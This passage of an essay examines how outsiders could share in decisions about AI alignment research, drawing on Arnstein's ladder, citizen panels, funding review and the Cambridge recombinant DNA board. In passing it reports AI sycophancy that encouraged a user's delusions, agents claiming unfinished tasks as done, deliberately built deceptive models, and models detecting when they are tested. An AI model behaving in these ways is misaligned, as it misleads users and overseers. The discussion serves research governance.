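Anthropic chose the research question and paid for the work. Deciding whether a question deserves funding takes a value judgement about whose problems come first and a technical judgement about whether anyone can make progress on it. Members of the public and affected people can help set priorities, while scientists from neighbouring fields are better placed to judge the chance of success. In 2022, an outside group could have asked why the team was making a chatbot more agreeable to raters before testing whether a model could fool those raters. The group would have needed expert advice on whether the models of the time were good enough for that test.

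Of the six decisions, the definition of "harmless" depends most on values, and the team left it to the raters. These raters, who were crowdworkers, chatted with the model and picked the more helpful of two answers. In separate conversations, they tried to provoke it into bad behaviour and picked the more harmful answer. Anthropic's researchers agreed with the workers' choices only about 63% of the time, where chance would give 50%. Carelessness and different ideas of harm may each explain some of the disagreement, but we can't tell how much from a single percentage.

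Before the rating began, a citizens' panel could have discussed what the words should mean, with help from ethicists and people with firsthand knowledge of particular harms. Researchers would still have had to test whether raters could apply the panel's definition consistently and whether a model could learn from their ratings.

Companies now put much more of their guidance in writing. In the January 2026 version of its constitution for Claude models, Anthropic asks the model to weigh how likely, severe and reversible a harm would be, among other things, and says that needless refusals have downsides too. OpenAI's Model Spec sets out rules for its models, with worked examples. Outsiders can read these documents and object to a particular sentence, which nobody could do with the unspoken intuitions of the 2022 raters. But because the companies write the documents, ordinary people's ideas of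 harm may carry less weight than they did when the raters had to define harm themselves.

Deciding how much evidence to demand also involves inductive risk, although it looks more technical. Suppose raters prefer the new model's answers in 55% of 400 independent comparisons. A statistician can work out that the true figure probably lies between 50% and 60%, and that four times as many comparisons would halve the uncertainty. But she has no special authority to say whether the improvement is certain enough to act on. In 2022 little depended on this decision because the assistant was a research prototype, so the team could reasonably set its own standard. If a company used the same ratings to justify releasing a model to the public, they would need much closer outside scrutiny.

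The study's riskiest procedure was probably the attempt to provoke the model, since it exposed the crowdworkers to disturbing text. Whether that exposure is acceptable, and for what pay, is largely a question of values. Former content moderators have done similar work and could help answer it. When a team deliberately builds a deceptive model, as Hubinger and colleagues did, more of the question is technical. A panel can't weigh the danger until security specialists have explained what the model can do and how well the laboratory has contained it.

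Anthropic published the paper and the workers' comparisons, including conversations in which the workers provoked the model, but not the trained model itself. Deciding what to publish involves both a technical question about how much the material would help someone do harm and a value question about how much of that risk to accept for the sake of openness. Specialists in security or biology can review sensitive material privately. A lay panel may need to see hazardous information in order to judge it, and every additional reader makes a leak more likely. Publication also affects what other outsiders can do later, since anyone can now ask a new group of people to judge the answers in the released comparisons.

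The last decision, whether to release the assistant, was hypothetical in 2022, as Anthropic did not launch a public chatbot until the following year. If it had released this assistant on the strength of the study, it would have had to infer from the claim that raters preferred the assistant's answers that the assistant was safe enough for the public to use. Independent evaluators can check the first claim. The second is partly a judgment about how much risk is acceptable. Since a release exposes people outside the company to whatever the tests missed, the public or its representatives have a strong case for helping to make that judgment.

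### How much power to hand over

An organisation that invites outsiders into a decision must also decide what happens when it disagrees with them. *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (Arnstein, 1969) ranks the possibilities on eight rungs. Arnstein had been chief adviser on citizen participation to the US government's Model Cities programme, which funded the renewal of poor neighbourhoods, and she took most of her examples from such programmes.

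Arnstein called the bottom two rungs of her ladder, manipulation and therapy, "non-participation". In manipulation, officials put residents on advisory committees to win their support for a plan. In therapy, they treat a complaint as a fault in the person who complains. Arnstein described a father whose baby died after a hospital doctor told him to take it home and give it sugar water. He complained to the board of the local community agency, which invited him to classes on child care.

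The next three rungs, informing, consultation and placation, let people hear and speak but leave the decision with the officials. At a meeting in Providence, Rhode Island, black residents asked why a neighbourhood that was half black would get four playgrounds in its white district and only two in its black one. An official answered with a long technical explanation of land costs, and the residents gave in and endorsed the plan. An alignment researcher could also end a discussion about values with a technical explanation, perhaps without meaning to.

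Consultation means asking for opinions with no promise to use them. It sometimes changes plans anyway. Planners in Denver thought residents who paid high prices in local shops needed consumer education. The residents explained that the shopkeepers also gave credit and cashed welfare cheques, and the planners agreed to set up credit institutions instead. Placation gives people seats on a board, but too few to win a vote.

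Only the top three rungs transfer real power. In a partnership, citizens and officials share decisions under rules that neither side can change alone. The residents' organisation in Philadelphia won five of the eleven seats on the policy committee and the right to hold back plans until the two sides had settled their differences. It also received more than $20,000 a month, part of which paid for its own planners and technicians. With delegated power, citizens have the dominant say, as in New Haven, where a neighbourhood corporation held eleven of twenty-one seats. With citizen control, residents run the programme themselves.

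Arnstein admitted that her ladder was a simplification, that real life might need 150 rungs, and that neither the powerful nor the powerless are a single bloc. The ladder also measures only how much power people have, not whether they understand the decision. This is a more serious limit for research, since few would want a randomly chosen panel to run a laboratory.

By her account, about fifteen of the first seventy-five Model Cities came to share significant power with residents, and in all but one of these, angry residents forced the negotiation. They had some leverage because they could oppose the city's application for a federal grant. A panel convened by an AI company has no similar leverage unless a funder or regulator makes the panel's agreement a condition of something the company wants.

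*Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman et al., 2025) adapts this kind of scale to AI. Its Democracy Levels framework describes how far an organisation has handed a decision to a democratic process, such as a citizens' panel. The paper's example is rules about AI persuasion, but the framework works equally well for a definition of "harmless".

| Level | Who decides | Applied to a definition of "harmless" |
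|---|---|---|
| L0 | The organisation alone | The company writes the definition |
| L1 | The organisation, after hearing from a panel that it chose to convene | The panel makes recommendations, and the company interprets them as it likes |
| L2 | The panel, unless the organisation amends or vetoes the result by a procedure or criteria fixed beforehand | The panel writes a usable definition, which the company can reject only on grounds it has already stated |
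| L3 | The panel, with no veto if the result is feasible and within its remit | The panel's definition binds the company |
| L4 | The panel, as at L3, and its meetings start automatically under set conditions | A new panel meets whenever the company plans to deploy a new model |
| L5 | A system of democratic bodies, which also decides when and how to use panels | Those bodies decide when to revise the definition and who should do it |

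Moving from L1 to L2 takes little extra work. In a project called Collective Constitutional AI, Anthropic asked a roughly representative group of Americans to propose and rate principles for a chatbot. Ovadya and colleagues place the project at L1 because the company alone decided how to use the results. They argue that it could have reached L2 if Anthropic had decided beforehand how it would edit, accept or reject the group's principles. A laboratory that wants to keep a veto can still write down its grounds for using it before it sees what the public proposes.

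Higher levels are not always better. Meta's Oversight Board, which rules on whether the company should remove particular posts, has binding power (L4), but Meta did not design it to represent the public. Meta's Community Forums on AI are meant to be representative, but they only inform the company (L1). Binding a company to the verdict of a badly briefed panel could also do more harm than ignoring it. The framework therefore assesses the quality of a process separately from its level, with criteria such as whether its members were well informed, whether they reached a decision specific enough to carry out, and whether the organisation can legally bind itself to the result.

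Ovadya and colleagues think the moral case for handing over a decision is strongest when it benefits or harms third parties who cannot easily opt out, and when its effects are large enough to justify the expense of a democratic process. One of their examples is the safety threshold that a model must meet before release. On these criteria, decisions about the acceptable risk of a release or a dangerous experiment deserve at least L2. A definition of harm that will shape a widely used product probably does too. A panel could reasonably control part of a research budget and only advise on the rest. The standard of evidence in an exploratory study can stay at L0. Decisions about hazardous publications may need a binding review by cleared specialists, which would constrain the researchers without being democratic.

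Some of the framework's developers work for organisations that run such processes or sell tools for them, so they have reason to be optimistic. The record in companies is less encouraging. *Going public* (2023), a study of commercial AI laboratories, found that their approach to participation was piecemeal, gave participants no decision-making power and had little lasting effect. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, notes that participation is hard to apply where a technology has no clear use case, as with general-purpose models. That is a good reason to give a panel one of the six decisions in a specific study, with examples of what the model might do, instead of asking it about alignment as a whole.

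### What AI researchers think about sharing decisions

Any of these arrangements needs the cooperation of researchers. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest survey of their opinions so far, conducted by a team at University College London. In the summer of 2024, the team emailed 99,516 people who had posted papers in four AI-related categories of a large preprint archive since 2020. Of the 7,595 who started the survey, 5,318 finished it, and the team analysed 4,260 responses from people who had also given consent. The published response rate of 7.6% counts everyone who started, but the analysed responses come from only about 4% of those invited. People with strong opinions about AI and society were probably more likely to reply.

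The team compared the answers with 2023 surveys of the British public and found that researchers were far more hopeful. About 87% of researchers thought that AI's benefits outweigh or balance its risks, compared with 57% of the public. Fewer than 1% of researchers thought that AI could not have a positive effect on people's lives, compared with 36% of the public. Researchers also cared less, on average, about whether an AI system can explain its decisions.

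The two groups' views on harms were much closer. Given a list of possible harms, both most often chose disinformation, the use of personal data without consent, and cybercrime. The researchers came from 92 countries and the public sample only from the UK, but the team found no substantial differences when it checked the British researchers separately. This agreement weakens the objection that the public shouldn't be involved because ordinary people worry about entirely different things from experts. It does not show that the two groups would agree on how to weigh one harm against another.

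In the survey's best-known result, only 3.4% of the 3,718 people who answered the question "What one thing most worries you about AI?" mentioned existential risk, meaning a catastrophic or irreversible harm such as human extinction. Malicious use was the most common worry, at 10.6%. O'Donovan and colleagues present the result as a corrective to the attention given to speculative, long-term dangers in AI safety.

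The figure supports a weaker claim than that, because the question asked for a single greatest worry, and a person who put the chance of extinction at 10% could still have answered "misinformation". In 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues asked 2,778 AI researchers directly about extinction. Between 38% and 51%, depending on the wording, gave at least a 10% chance of an outcome that bad. The London team's criticism that this survey treats researchers as forecasters is fair, but the two results do not contradict each other.

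The 3.4% also depends on how the team sorted the answers, because it counted "alignment and control" as a separate worry, at 4.0%. One answer could fall into up to three categories, so between 4.0% and 7.4% of respondents mentioned at least one of the two worries. Karanam, who did most of the sorting, agrees in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that the 3% figure "doesn't tell the full story", though she thinks such fears remain a small part of the picture.

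The UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Visions, values, voices* (2025), an earlier report on the same survey, concludes that researchers want the public involved "downstream, not upstream". Downstream decisions are about how people use and regulate a finished technology, and upstream decisions are about what scientists study and how. Of the six decisions, only the claim behind a release is clearly downstream, so a laboratory that opens the other five should expect some resistance from its own staff.

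The same report finds that researchers tend to hold a "deficit model" of the public, meaning they blame public mistrust of AI on ignorance. When asked about their greatest worry, 5.4% of researchers mentioned the public's poor understanding of AI, while 0.1% (about four people) mentioned the public's lack of a say in how AI is governed.

According to the Science Museum Group, only 12% of people in a British survey felt the public was involved enough in decisions about science and technology, down from 21% in 2008.

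Two thirds of the researchers, though, agreed that people who create AI systems should be responsible for those systems' effects in the world, and a majority thought the technology industry has too big a role in setting research priorities. So they were not simply defending their own power. Someone who wants outsiders to help with research agendas might win more support by presenting outsiders as a counterweight to companies than as a check on scientists.

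It is unclear how far any of this applies to alignment researchers, because the survey did not identify them and they would have been a small minority of a sample that ranged from computer vision to the use of AI in other sciences. More than three quarters of respondents worked in universities or research organisations, while a good deal of alignment research happens in companies and appears on websites and forums that the team did not search. Alignment researchers would almost certainly mention existential risk more often, since it is the reason many of them chose the field. Opinions may also have changed since the survey, which, as Tech Brew's *AI researchers are split on how AI will impact society* (2025) pointed out, took place before the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer.

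The survey does show that alignment researchers cannot assume that other AI researchers share their priorities. An alignment laboratory that invited computer-vision specialists to review its agenda would probably hear more about misuse and misinformation than about losing control of AI. The laboratory would have to ask its own staff whether they would accept a citizens' panel on the definition of harm or on a dangerous experiment.

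## Giving outsiders a part in setting priorities and awarding funds

Most alignment funders publish little about how they choose which questions to pay for. The Alignment Project, a £27 million fund led by the UK AI Security Institute, has published its rules in some detail, so readers can see where outsiders could have taken part and whether they did.

### How the Alignment Project chose its projects

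The first round drew more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. The institute shortlisted 101 and funded 60, or about one in thirteen applications.

Applicants began with a short expression of interest, which allowed them 500 words to explain the problem and their solution. The UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* lists five criteria for judging it:

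- Relevance: the project fits the fund's aims and fills a gap in knowledge.
- Feasibility: the team could carry out the plan with the time and money it asks for.
- Innovation: the work goes beyond small improvements to what exists.
- Actionability: the project will produce something tangible, with a route by which industry, regulators or others could use it.
- Capacity: the team has the skills and track record to deliver, and its budget is reasonable.

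An application had to meet all five criteria. The UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) explains who applied them. "Research Sponsors" from the institute read the expressions of interest, then spent several weeks helping shortlisted applicants improve their plans and budgets. A separate panel of expert reviewers assessed the full applications, and a board made the final decisions. The sponsors could not sit on the panel because they might have favoured applications they had helped to improve.

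The first stage eliminated about seven in eight applications, while three in five of those shortlisted won a grant. An outsider who joined only the final panel would not have seen the roughly 700 proposals the sponsors had already rejected.

The guidance gives lay reviewers and people affected by AI systems no role at either stage. The UK AI Security Institute did not publish the panel's membership, so a lay person may have sat on it, but no rule required one. The institute names seven expert advisers who guide the fund's direction. All seven do research or run a research organisation, and most are computer scientists.

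The fund tried hard to attract researchers from outside the field. It invited people who had never considered alignment, and the winners include economists, mathematicians and cognitive scientists. This brought more people into alignment research but did not widen the group that decides what research is worth doing.

One would-be applicant asked how the board would balance projects with immediate benefits against those that might matter more in the long term. The institute replied that it would consider both and had no preference, which left one of the most value-laden choices in the process to the board's discretion. Another asked how the fund would make its results accessible to the public. The institute cited the actionability criterion but offered no specific measures.

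Companies had a clearer way to influence the awards. Each of the fund's backers could score applications by its own criteria, and Anthropic was a backer from the start. OpenAI joined in February 2026, three months after the planned date for first-round decisions. Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund* quotes the company's assurance that its money does not influence the selection process and only lets the fund support more projects that have already passed. The timing makes that plausible for the first round. In a later round, OpenAI would also be entitled to score applications by its own criteria, though it could decline to.

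The UK AI Security Institute has not held a second round in which it could have changed any of this. The UK government announced in February 2026 that one would open in the summer. By mid-August, the institute's *The Alignment Project* said that applications were closed and that a similar programme was unlikely in 2026, although the institute expected to offer other academic grants. Those grants will need their own rules, so the institute could include outsiders from the beginning.

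### Who wrote the Singapore Consensus

A fund can only choose among the proposals it receives, and researchers tend to propose work on problems their field already considers important. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known attempt to list those problems for AI safety as a whole.

A planning committee of eight academics from the United States, Canada, China and Singapore prepared a draft. They based it on the International AI Safety Report, an evidence review backed by 33 governments, and on existing research agendas, including those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the UK institute. More than 100 people from 11 countries discussed the draft at a conference in Singapore on 26 April 2025. After several rounds of comments, the final text kept the points on which participants broadly agreed.

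The participants came from AI companies, universities, government institutes and civil society, including the campaign group ControlAI. Each appears in the list of contributors under an organisation's name. The process did not include a survey of the public or a meeting with people harmed by AI systems.

This way of working is likely to miss some kinds of questions, because someone at the conference has to think of any question missing from the existing agendas and then persuade the others to include it. The 2025 edition also avoids the hardest part of setting priorities. It sorts research into assessing risks, building trustworthy systems and controlling them after release, but does not rank these areas against one another, so a funder who can afford only half of the list needs other advice on which half to choose.

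*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) updated the list after a second conference, held in May 2026 with participants from 13 countries. The new steering committee includes a member from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI companies. The update added a fourth area, societal resilience, because efforts to prevent harm had not been enough. It describes a growing number of cyberattacks and fake sexual images, and suicides in which chatbots had been involved. Harm to the public therefore changed the agenda, but only after experts had noticed it and decided what it meant for research.

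*Strengthening global AI safety*, an article on the OECD's AI website, describes the Consensus as a living document that will take in feedback from governments, industry and civil society. Finlay (2026) is among those calling for such exercises to be more inclusive. She heads the Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include AI companies and civil society groups, and she contributed to the 2026 edition. In *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few*, she calls for linking the Consensus with the UN's scientific panel on AI and a forthcoming report from the Global South. This would bring in more countries and disciplines, but nearly everyone involved would still be an expert.

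### How patients and clinicians agree on a list

Medicine has a well-tested procedure for ranking research questions with the people the answers will affect. The James Lind Alliance, a British non-profit initiative founded in 2004, runs "priority setting partnerships", each covering one condition or area of care and usually taking more than a year.

A partnership begins with a steering group in which patients, carers and clinicians have equal representation. The group sets the scope of the exercise and takes responsibility for it, with help from an Alliance adviser. It then surveys patients, carers and clinicians about what they would like research to find out. Many of the answers overlap or are too vague to study, so the organisers combine and reword them into perhaps 40 to 70 clear questions. They then remove any that published research has already answered.

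In a second survey, a wide range of patients, carers and clinicians choose the questions that matter most to them, which cuts the list to between 20 and 30. The Malnutrition Priority Setting Partnership's *A short guide for participants to the Malnutrition Priority Setting* (2019) describes the last step, a workshop. Small groups receive about 25 questions printed on cards, which a facilitator lays on a table and helps them put in order. Participants then discuss the combined rankings until they agree on a "Top 10", which the partnership publishes and takes to funders.

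Two rules limit the influence of people with a professional interest in the result. Organisations with a commercial interest in the topic may not fund the partnership, and researchers who do not also treat patients may advise but not vote.

Katherine Deane and colleagues described a completed priority-setting exercise on Parkinson's disease in BMJ Open in 2014. About 1,000 people answered the first survey and submitted about 4,100 questions, which the organisers reduced to 94. After a second survey, 26 questions went to a workshop of 27 people. The participants' first choice was to find treatments that reduce balance problems and falls. Stress and anxiety, poor sleep and urinary problems also made the Top 10. People with Parkinson's deal with these problems every day, and a researcher who studies how brain cells die might not have ranked them so high.

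In 2015, Sally Crowe and colleagues found a similar difference across many conditions when they compared the priorities set by 14 partnerships of patients and clinicians against registered trials in the same areas. Drugs made up 18% of the treatments the partnerships wanted studied, but 37% of those in trials without commercial funding and 86% of those in commercial trials. The comparison is rough, because trials are only one kind of research and drug companies have to run them to get a licence. Still, the gap was widest in commercial trials, and companies also fund much of alignment research.

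Funders do not have to fund the questions that a priority-setting partnership publishes. The NIHR Oxford Biomedical Research Centre's *Study probes effectiveness of efforts to involve patients and public* (2019) reports that partnerships vary considerably in how much they influence the research that is done. Involving a funder from the start probably helps. The National Institute for Health and Care Research (NIHR), a major public funder of British health research, now coordinates the James Lind Alliance. In 2025, one NIHR programme offered money specifically for questions from the partnerships (Health and Care Research Wales, *2025/331 NIHR James Lind Alliance Priority Setting Partnerships rolling funding opportunity*).

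### Patients on funding panels

Two American funders go further and give patients a vote on individual grants. Congress funds the older one, the Congressionally Directed Medical Research Programs, through the Department of Defense. The programs began with breast cancer research in the early 1990s, after patients campaigned, and added "consumer reviewers" to their scientific panels in 1995.

A consumer reviewer is usually a patient, a survivor or a family member. An advocacy or support group has to nominate them, so they tend to know other people with the disease. They need no scientific training. The programme introduces them to the review process and pairs newcomers with an experienced consumer as a mentor. They read the proposals, comment on how much the research could matter to patients, join the discussion and score each proposal. Their votes count the same as the scientists'. Consumers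 also sit on the second panel, which chooses among the well-scored proposals according to the programme's goals.

Yvonne Andejeski and colleagues examined the scores from the breast cancer panels in *Quantitative impact of including consumers in the scientific review of breast cancer research proposals* (2002). Consumers and scientists mostly scored proposals alike, and including the consumers' votes made little difference to most panel scores. This eases the worry that lay reviewers will harm a panel's judgement, but gives less encouragement to people who hope they will change it. The scores alone cannot show whether the consumers reached the same view independently, were persuaded, or deferred to the scientists.

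The Patient-Centered Outcomes Research Institute (PCORI), which Congress created in 2010 to fund comparisons of treatments, offers better evidence on this point because it recorded scores before and after discussion. PCORI recruits patients and stakeholders, such as clinicians, insurers and patient advocates, and trains them to review proposals. These reviewers focus on whether a study could improve care and whether it measures outcomes that patients value. Scientists take the lead in judging technical merit, but all reviewers give each proposal an overall score.

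In a 2014 paper in the *Annals of Internal Medicine*, Rachael Fleurence and colleagues analysed the first round, held in 2012. Scientists alone scored 480 applications. A mixed group of 59 scientists, 21 patients and 31 stakeholders then reviewed the best of these. The three kinds of reviewer agreed very little before they met, but much more after discussion. Of the 25 proposals that won funding, only 13 had been in the scientists' original top 25.

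The other 12 may not be due to the patients, because the second stage also had different scientists and a face-to-face discussion. Panels made up entirely of experts often disagree too. In 2014, the organisers of NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, sent 166 papers to two separate committees. One committee rejected more than half of the papers that the other accepted. A second panel of scientists might have changed PCORI's list about as much as the mixed panel did. To isolate the effect of the patients, a funder would have to send the same proposals to several panels, some with lay members and some without.

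Both schemes depend on Congress for funding. Congress has funded PCORI until 2029, but it funds the Department of Defense programmes year by year, and their funding fell from about $1.5 billion in 2024 to $650 million in 2025.

### How far two votes can move a score

Lay reviewers' effect on a panel's score depends partly on their share of the votes. Suppose a panel has ten scientists and two lay reviewers, and its score is the average of all twelve. If both lay reviewers score a proposal one point worse than they otherwise would, the average worsens by 2/12 of a point, or about 0.17.

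Whether this matters depends on how close a proposal is to the funding cutoff. The Department of Defense programmes give proposals overall scores from 1.0 (best) to 5.0 (worst). Suppose a fund pays for every proposal that scores 1.9 or better. A proposal that the scientists score at 1.8 on average would be funded if the two lay reviewers agreed, but if both gave it 2.8, the panel's average would become 1.97 and it would be rejected. A proposal that the scientists score at 1.5 would survive the same one-point disagreement, since two lay scores of 2.5 would only bring its average to 1.67.

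With this mix of reviewers, the lay members can change the outcome only if their average score differs from the scientists' average by more than six times the distance between the scientists' average and the line. To block the proposal that the scientists scored at 1.5, the lay members would have to score it worse than 3.9.

Few proposals are close enough to the funding line for that to happen. If a panel like this one had scored the Alignment Project's 101 shortlisted applications, and the scores were spread evenly over two points, about eight applications would lie within 0.17 points of the line on each side. A one-point difference in the lay scores could change the outcome for those 16 or so, but not for the other 85.

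Lay reviewers who are consistently stricter than scientists may not change which proposals get funded. Many funds rank proposals and fund them in order until the money runs out. If the lay reviewers score every proposal one point worse than the scientists do, every average shifts by the same 0.17 and the order doesn't change. Their scores change an award only when they disagree with the scientists about which proposals are better.

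A fund can give lay reviewers more influence by appointing more of them. Patients and stakeholders made up 52 of the 111 reviewers in PCORI's first round. On a panel with the same proportions, a one-point difference in their scores would move the average by 0.47 points instead of 0.17.

A funder can also give lay reviewers time to talk with the scientists. If the two lay reviewers on the panel of twelve change their scores by a point and persuade five scientists to do the same, the average moves by 7/12, or 0.58. Their argument then affects the average more than their own votes do. But if they give way to the ten confident scientists, they will have no effect, even if the rules give everyone an equal vote.

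Instead of averaging judgements, a fund could require applications to pass every criterion, as the Alignment Project did, and let lay reviewers decide one of them. Two lay reviewers could then stop any proposal, however much the scientists liked it. That is too much power over a question they are badly placed to judge, such as feasibility. It might be reasonable for a narrower question, such as whether a study that recruits members of the public treats them fairly.

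### Who would take the patient's place

Patients have a good claim to a seat on a medical panel because they know the illness first-hand. Alignment has no single equivalent group, although some people come close.

The nearest equivalent is probably someone whom a misaligned system has already harmed. Bengio and colleagues list sycophancy among the problems that need research. A sycophantic model agrees with its users even when their beliefs are false or dangerous. A mother whose son became unwell while a chatbot encouraged his delusions knows things that a research team may not, such as how the conversations changed over several months and what finally made him stop. She might ask in a survey, "Why did it keep agreeing with him?" The organisers could turn this into a research question about how a model's willingness to contradict a user changes over a long conversation.

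Some people whom AI has hurt would fall outside the scope. If a man uses an image generator to make a fake nude picture of a classmate, he has seriously wronged her, but the system has done what he asked. This is misuse, and technical alignment research might do little to prevent it. A steering group would have to explain this limit clearly and tactfully, or it would collect thousands of answers that it could not use.

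In an alignment partnership, people who supervise AI systems at work could take the clinicians' place. A programmer who lets an AI agent edit code all day sees it claim to have finished tasks it has not done, and so does a hospital manager who uses one to sort referrals. Neither needs to know how the model was trained. If the partnership also copied the Alliance's voting rule, alignment researchers could advise but not vote. That would include most of the people who wrote the Singapore Consensus.

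The evidence check would be harder than in medicine, which has many systematic reviews that pull together all the good studies of a question. Alignment has few, so deciding that research has already answered a question would often depend on expert opinion. This would let researchers remove questions they find naive. A partnership could limit this by publishing every question it removes, with the reason. It would also have to work quickly, because the Singapore Consensus needed a new section after 13 months, about as long as a partnership takes to produce its first list.

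Three projects funded by the Alignment Project show that lay reviewers could be far more useful on some projects than on others. Economists at Yale and MIT are modelling how an AI system adapts to its users' preferences over time and what it should remember or forget. Ordinary users could say a good deal about that, including which memories they would find helpful or disturbing. LawZero's project includes a system that tracks where information comes from, so that a model can separate fact from opinion. A lay reviewer could reasonably ask who decides which sources count as trustworthy. A Stanford project is testing a new optimiser (the procedure that adjusts a model during training) in the hope of making the results more predictable. A lay reviewer could ask what would follow if it worked, but could not judge whether it is likely to work.

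Consumer reviewers in the Department of Defense programmes face the same difficulty with laboratory biology, and they concentrate on what the work could mean for patients. An alignment fund could similarly ask lay reviewers to concentrate on its actionability criterion. They would help more at the start, when the fund decides which topics to invite proposals on, than at the end, when much of the remaining disagreement is technical.

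The medical analogy does not hold for harms that have not happened yet. Medical schemes already hear from people who speak for others, such as parents of premature babies or spouses of people with dementia, but those people know the person they speak for and have seen the illness. Nobody has first-hand experience of an AI system that has permanently escaped human control. People who have worked on nuclear safety or air accidents have experience of guarding against rare disasters and could be useful reviewers, but they would take part as specialists from a neighbouring field.

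### Would lay priorities neglect future harms?

The main worry about giving lay people a say in the agenda is that their priorities will probably favour present harms if the people who can speak from experience have all experienced present harms. O'Donovan and colleagues found that the British public's most common concerns are present harms such as disinformation and cybercrime. A partnership that simply asked people what worried them might drop loss of control at the second survey, before the workshop could discuss it. Someone who thinks that loss of control could kill everyone would consider this omission disastrous.

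Part of the reply is that the two kinds of harm can have the same cause. A model becomes sycophantic when its training rewards it for pleasing the people who rate its answers. Many researchers fear that a much more capable system trained in a similar way would learn to deceive its evaluators. A method that stops a chatbot from flattering a lonely user might therefore help researchers understand the more dangerous case. This is a good reason to fund some of the work that affected people ask for, but the overlap is partial. A fix for flattery in today's models may fail once a system can detect when researchers are testing it, and Bengio and colleagues report that some models have begun to do this.

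The scope of the exercise also affects which priorities emerge. The Parkinson's partnership covered the management of the disease, and its Top 10 was, unsurprisingly, mostly about symptoms. Deane and colleagues noted that the participants hoped above all for a cure. In the meantime, they wanted help with falls. An alignment partnership could run two surveys, one about systems that people use now and another about the more capable systems that companies are trying to build, with a short explanation of what those systems might do. The organisers would have to write that explanation carefully, because an alarming one could steer respondents towards the answers the organisers wanted.

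Experts have biases too. Researchers who chose the field because they feared human extinction are probably influenced by that fear when they rank a proposal about lonely teenagers. Replacing lay reviewers with experts may change the bias in the agenda, but does not remove it.

A funder can avoid making research on present harms and research on future harms compete for every grant by dividing its budget between them first. A fund the size of the Alignment Project might set aside £8 million for questions that affected people have ranked, and leave the other £19 million to expert panels that consider the longer term. That protects research on future harms from being outvoted, and gives people with experience of present harms real influence over a smaller sum. Deciding how large each share should be is difficult. Affected people should not decide it alone, since nobody can speak from experience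 about future harms, and researchers who depend on the other share have an obvious interest in the result. A panel chosen by lot, with time to hear from both groups, would be better placed to advise on it than either.

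## Giving outsiders a vote on whether risky research goes ahead

A funder often approves a project long before the team has worked out the details of its experiments, so a vote on funding doesn't settle whether a particular experiment is safe enough to run. The people the experiment could hurt have a strong claim to a say in that decision. For fifty years, biologists have worked under arrangements that give outsiders such a say, and climate researchers have tried them more recently.

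### Recombinant DNA in Cambridge

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to join DNA from one organism to DNA from another. They usually put the result, recombinant DNA, into a common gut bacterium, which copied it as it multiplied. Some biologists feared that a bacterium carrying genes from a tumour virus, for example, might escape and infect people. In 1974 a group of leading researchers asked their colleagues to stop the most worrying experiments. About 150 people, most of them molecular biologists, met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 to decide how to resume the work. They agreed to match the precautions to the estimated danger of each experiment and to put off the most dangerous ones.

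Asilomar became famous as an example of scientists restraining themselves, but most of the people who set the rules also wanted to do the experiments. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, then released guidelines on 23 June 1976 with four levels of laboratory containment, from P1 (ordinary good practice) to P4 (sealed facilities for the deadliest germs).

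On the same day, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, held a packed hearing on Harvard's plan to build a P3 laboratory. The mayor, Alfred Vellucci, a longtime opponent of the university, hoped for a two-year ban. After a second hearing in July, the council voted 5–4 for a three-month "good faith" moratorium on P3 and P4 experiments, according to Science for the People's *Current Opinion*, a column in a magazine run by radical scientists. Less hazardous work could continue. The council also asked for a Cambridge Experimentation Review Board to study the question.

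The city manager, James Sullivan, chose the members. In a letter for the City of Cambridge (1976), he told the council that he had rejected a mixture of supporters, opponents and neutral citizens because he expected it to spend its time fighting over the neutral ones. He also rejected a committee of biologists, because biologists disagreed about the hazards and he doubted that he could find knowledgeable ones without fixed views. Instead, he appointed nine residents "from different walks of life", including a former mayor who was now a businessman, a structural engineer, a public health nurse, a nun who was secretary to a hospital's board of directors, and a doctor who specialised in infectious diseases.

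One official had picked all nine reviewers. None was a research scientist, but they were not a cross-section of the city. At least five had some connection with health care or health policy, and the doctor among them barely counts as a lay reviewer.

Sullivan asked them the narrow question of whether P3 research in Cambridge could harm public health. They could hire consultants, inspect laboratory designs and ask for reports from the safety committees at Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Their verdict was only advice to the city's health commissioner, who was also their first chairman.

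The local news site Cambridge Day reports that the board met twice a week for four months and heard arguments from both sides, as a jury would. Members also visited the researchers. Phillip Sharp, an MIT biologist who explained his colleagues' plans to them, recalls in *From Controversy to Cure*, "I think we built a relationship."

In December the board agreed unanimously that the research should go ahead under the NIH guidelines, with some extra conditions. The council extended the moratorium while it considered the report. It rejected Vellucci's amendment for a total ban and, on 7 February 1977, seven months after the first vote, passed the City of Cambridge's *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant DNA Molecule Technology* (1977) by nine votes to none.

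The ordinance made the NIH guidelines binding on every recombinant DNA experiment in the city, whoever paid for it. Laboratories had to write a safety manual and train all their staff. For P3 experiments, they had to use weakened bacteria that were unlikely to survive outside the laboratory. They also had to test whether their organisms resisted common antibiotics, try to detect any that had colonised workers' guts, and report unusual illnesses. A new city committee would review every proposal, visit laboratories and create a way for staff to report violations. Offenders faced a fine of $200 a day and possible closure. The most hazardous class of experiment remained illegal.

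*DNA Is Here to Stay*, in The Harvard Crimson, reports that the liveliest argument at one of the council's last meetings on the subject was over who should pay the committee's annual cost of $11,000 to $24,000.

### What each side concluded

Scientists on both sides of the debate praised the board. The Harvard Crimson's *DNA Eventually* quoted George Wald, a Nobel-winning biologist who opposed the research, as saying that the board had done a "highly successful job educating itself". Matthew Meselson, who supported the research, was also impressed.

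Time's *Doomsday* reported that most researchers were relieved, because the city's standards were only slightly stricter than the NIH's and the threat of crippling local bans had receded for a while. Critics had lost the argument about the laboratory but thought they had won a broader one about who should control research. Science for the People's *Dealing With Experts* declared that the research was no longer a matter for scientists' "self regulation", and The Harvard Crimson's *Town Gown Relations* called the council's action a precedent for citizen control over scientific work.

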